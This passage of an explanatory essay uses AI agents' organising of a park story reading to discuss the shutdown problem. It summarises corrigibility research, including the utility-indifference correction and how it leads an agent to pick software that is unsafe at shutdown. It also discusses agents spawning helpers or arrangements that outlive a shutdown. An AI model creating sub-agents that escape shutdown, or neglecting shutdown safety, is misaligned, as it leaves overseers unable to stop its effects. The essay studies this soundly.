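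Fable 5 came back after what AI Digest calls "weeks of silence", and by 6 July it was running an online shop. Its withdrawal probably hurt the event somewhat, since it had built the tools and tested every handout but was absent that night. But both tools worked, and the worst problems that evening had other causes.

### Ending the Village on 17 June 2025

To see how these things are related, suppose the staff had decided on the night of 17 June 2025 to end the Village for good, switched off the agents and done nothing else. The reasoning below about this hypothetical case is not part of the record.

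If the project had shut down before the reading, Schiavo would still have gone to Dolores Park. The person filming, a friend of the developers, would presumably have come too, unless somebody mentioned that the project was over. Most of the guests would also have come, because the agents would not have told them about the shutdown. So 20 or so people might still have gathered at 7 pm.

They might not have had a story to hear. The agents sent Schiavo the slides only after they came back online on 18 June. Without that message, she would have had the title, the number of votes and a one-line description. She might have found *Resonance* on the agents' website, but nobody could have repaired the broken branch for her, because she could not edit the slides. The evening would probably have turned into a picnic with an odd explanation. (The runners would still have had too much pizza.)

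If the staff had done nothing, the result would have been a wasted evening and an unnecessary trip for the guest from Austin. They could have prevented this in perhaps an hour by finding Schiavo's address in Sonnet's email and those of the two other willing facilitators in Opus's, writing to them and to the people on the form, and posting a cancellation on Twitter. Someone could also have gone to the park to meet anyone who missed the news.

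Running the agents for one more session might have been the easiest way to cancel the event, since they had the contacts and the Twitter account, and guests were expecting to hear from them. But the staff would have had to trust the agents to cancel it properly, and they had recently spent four days looking for a mailing list that did not exist. If the Village ended because the agents had become unreliable, the staff would have been wiser to write the messages themselves.

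### Shutdown and the systems an agent creates

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had described a more serious form of this problem ten years earlier. The paper calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. One requirement is that the system create new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, since otherwise switching off the original would achieve little.

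They show how easily a design can fail this requirement. In their model, an agent has a normal goal, which scores outcomes by a function U<sub>N</sub>, and a shutdown goal, U<sub>S</sub>, which applies if someone presses a button. To keep the agent from either preventing or causing the press, they add a correction to the shutdown score. For a first action *a*, the correction is

f(*a*) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; *a*] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | pressed; *a*]

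where E means the expected value. The agent then expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to pay anything to change the odds.

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy building machinery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick version of the software scores 10 in normal use but −100 in a shutdown, because it leaves the machines running. A careful version scores 9.9 in normal use and 0 in a shutdown, because it stops the machines safely. The correction adds 110 to the quick version's shutdown score and 9.9 to the careful version's, so each version scores the same whether or not someone presses the button. The agent therefore chooses the quick version, even if a shutdown is very likely. The researchers prove that this happens no matter how small the gain or how large the damage.

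For the park reading, being careful would have meant adding a line to Sonnet's email that told Schiavo whom to contact if the agents stopped responding. The line would have taken seconds to write and been useful mainly if the agents stopped. Sonnet most likely didn't think of it, and the Village's agents don't follow a formula like this one. But an agent designed to follow it would have a reason to leave the line out if writing it took any effort at all.

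Requiring the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else doesn't work either, because it might then put enormous effort into repeatedly checking that it could stop. Soares and colleagues also ask what stopping should involve. If an agent has begun a building, dropping the controls at once might endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built might keep parts of the agent running for days. Using one last session to cancel a reading involves a very mild version of the same choice.

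Later work has made some progress on agents that create other agents. *Human Control* (2023) reviews an improved design that discourages an agent from building helpers that ignore shutdown, but gives it no reason to inform the human properly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to alter an agent's goal so that it and every agent descended from it accept changes, with no loss of performance as long as nobody requests a change. The analysis assumes we know which actions would create agents without this property. Even the Village's staff would have struggled to list those actions.

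*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead narrows the problem to how an agent should respond to a shutdown request in specified circumstances, leaving out the requirement to preserve safety measures. That makes the problem more manageable, but for the reading, the omitted requirement matters most. All the agents stopped when the staff paused them, and nobody has reported that any resisted.

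### Whether a volunteer counts

Soares and colleagues write about machines and software and don't discuss human helpers. There is a reasonable case for including them, because it makes little difference to someone trying to end the project whether a program or a person carries out the next step. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) treats a sub-agent as a new physical process that the main agent starts, such as a second assembly line in a car factory, which the main agent can build with or without a way to stop it. An agent also started Schiavo's trip to the park, by email, and the trip continued after that agent stopped.

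But the agents had not built Schiavo, and she did not take orders from them. She had her own reasons for going and could have refused at any point. She would probably have refused a harmful request, and she had already planned to veto anything absurd on the picnic shopping list. The staff could switch off Sonnet, but they could only ask Schiavo not to read a story in a public park.

Applying the rule literally to the volunteer would also be a bad idea. An agent that recruited only people who obey shutdown commands would be looking for obedient helpers, when a volunteer's own judgement is one of the better safeguards against a bad plan. It seems more sensible for the shutdown to cover the agent's arrangement with the volunteer but not the volunteer herself. The agent can't guarantee that she will stop, but it can make sure she knows who runs the project and the staff know she is coming.

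Schiavo knew that AI agents had organised the reading, but not that they were off for most of the day. She therefore had no way to tell an ordinary pause from the end of the project, which limited her judgement as a safeguard. Sonnet could have prepared her for both by giving her the agents' hours and the address of the staff's help desk.
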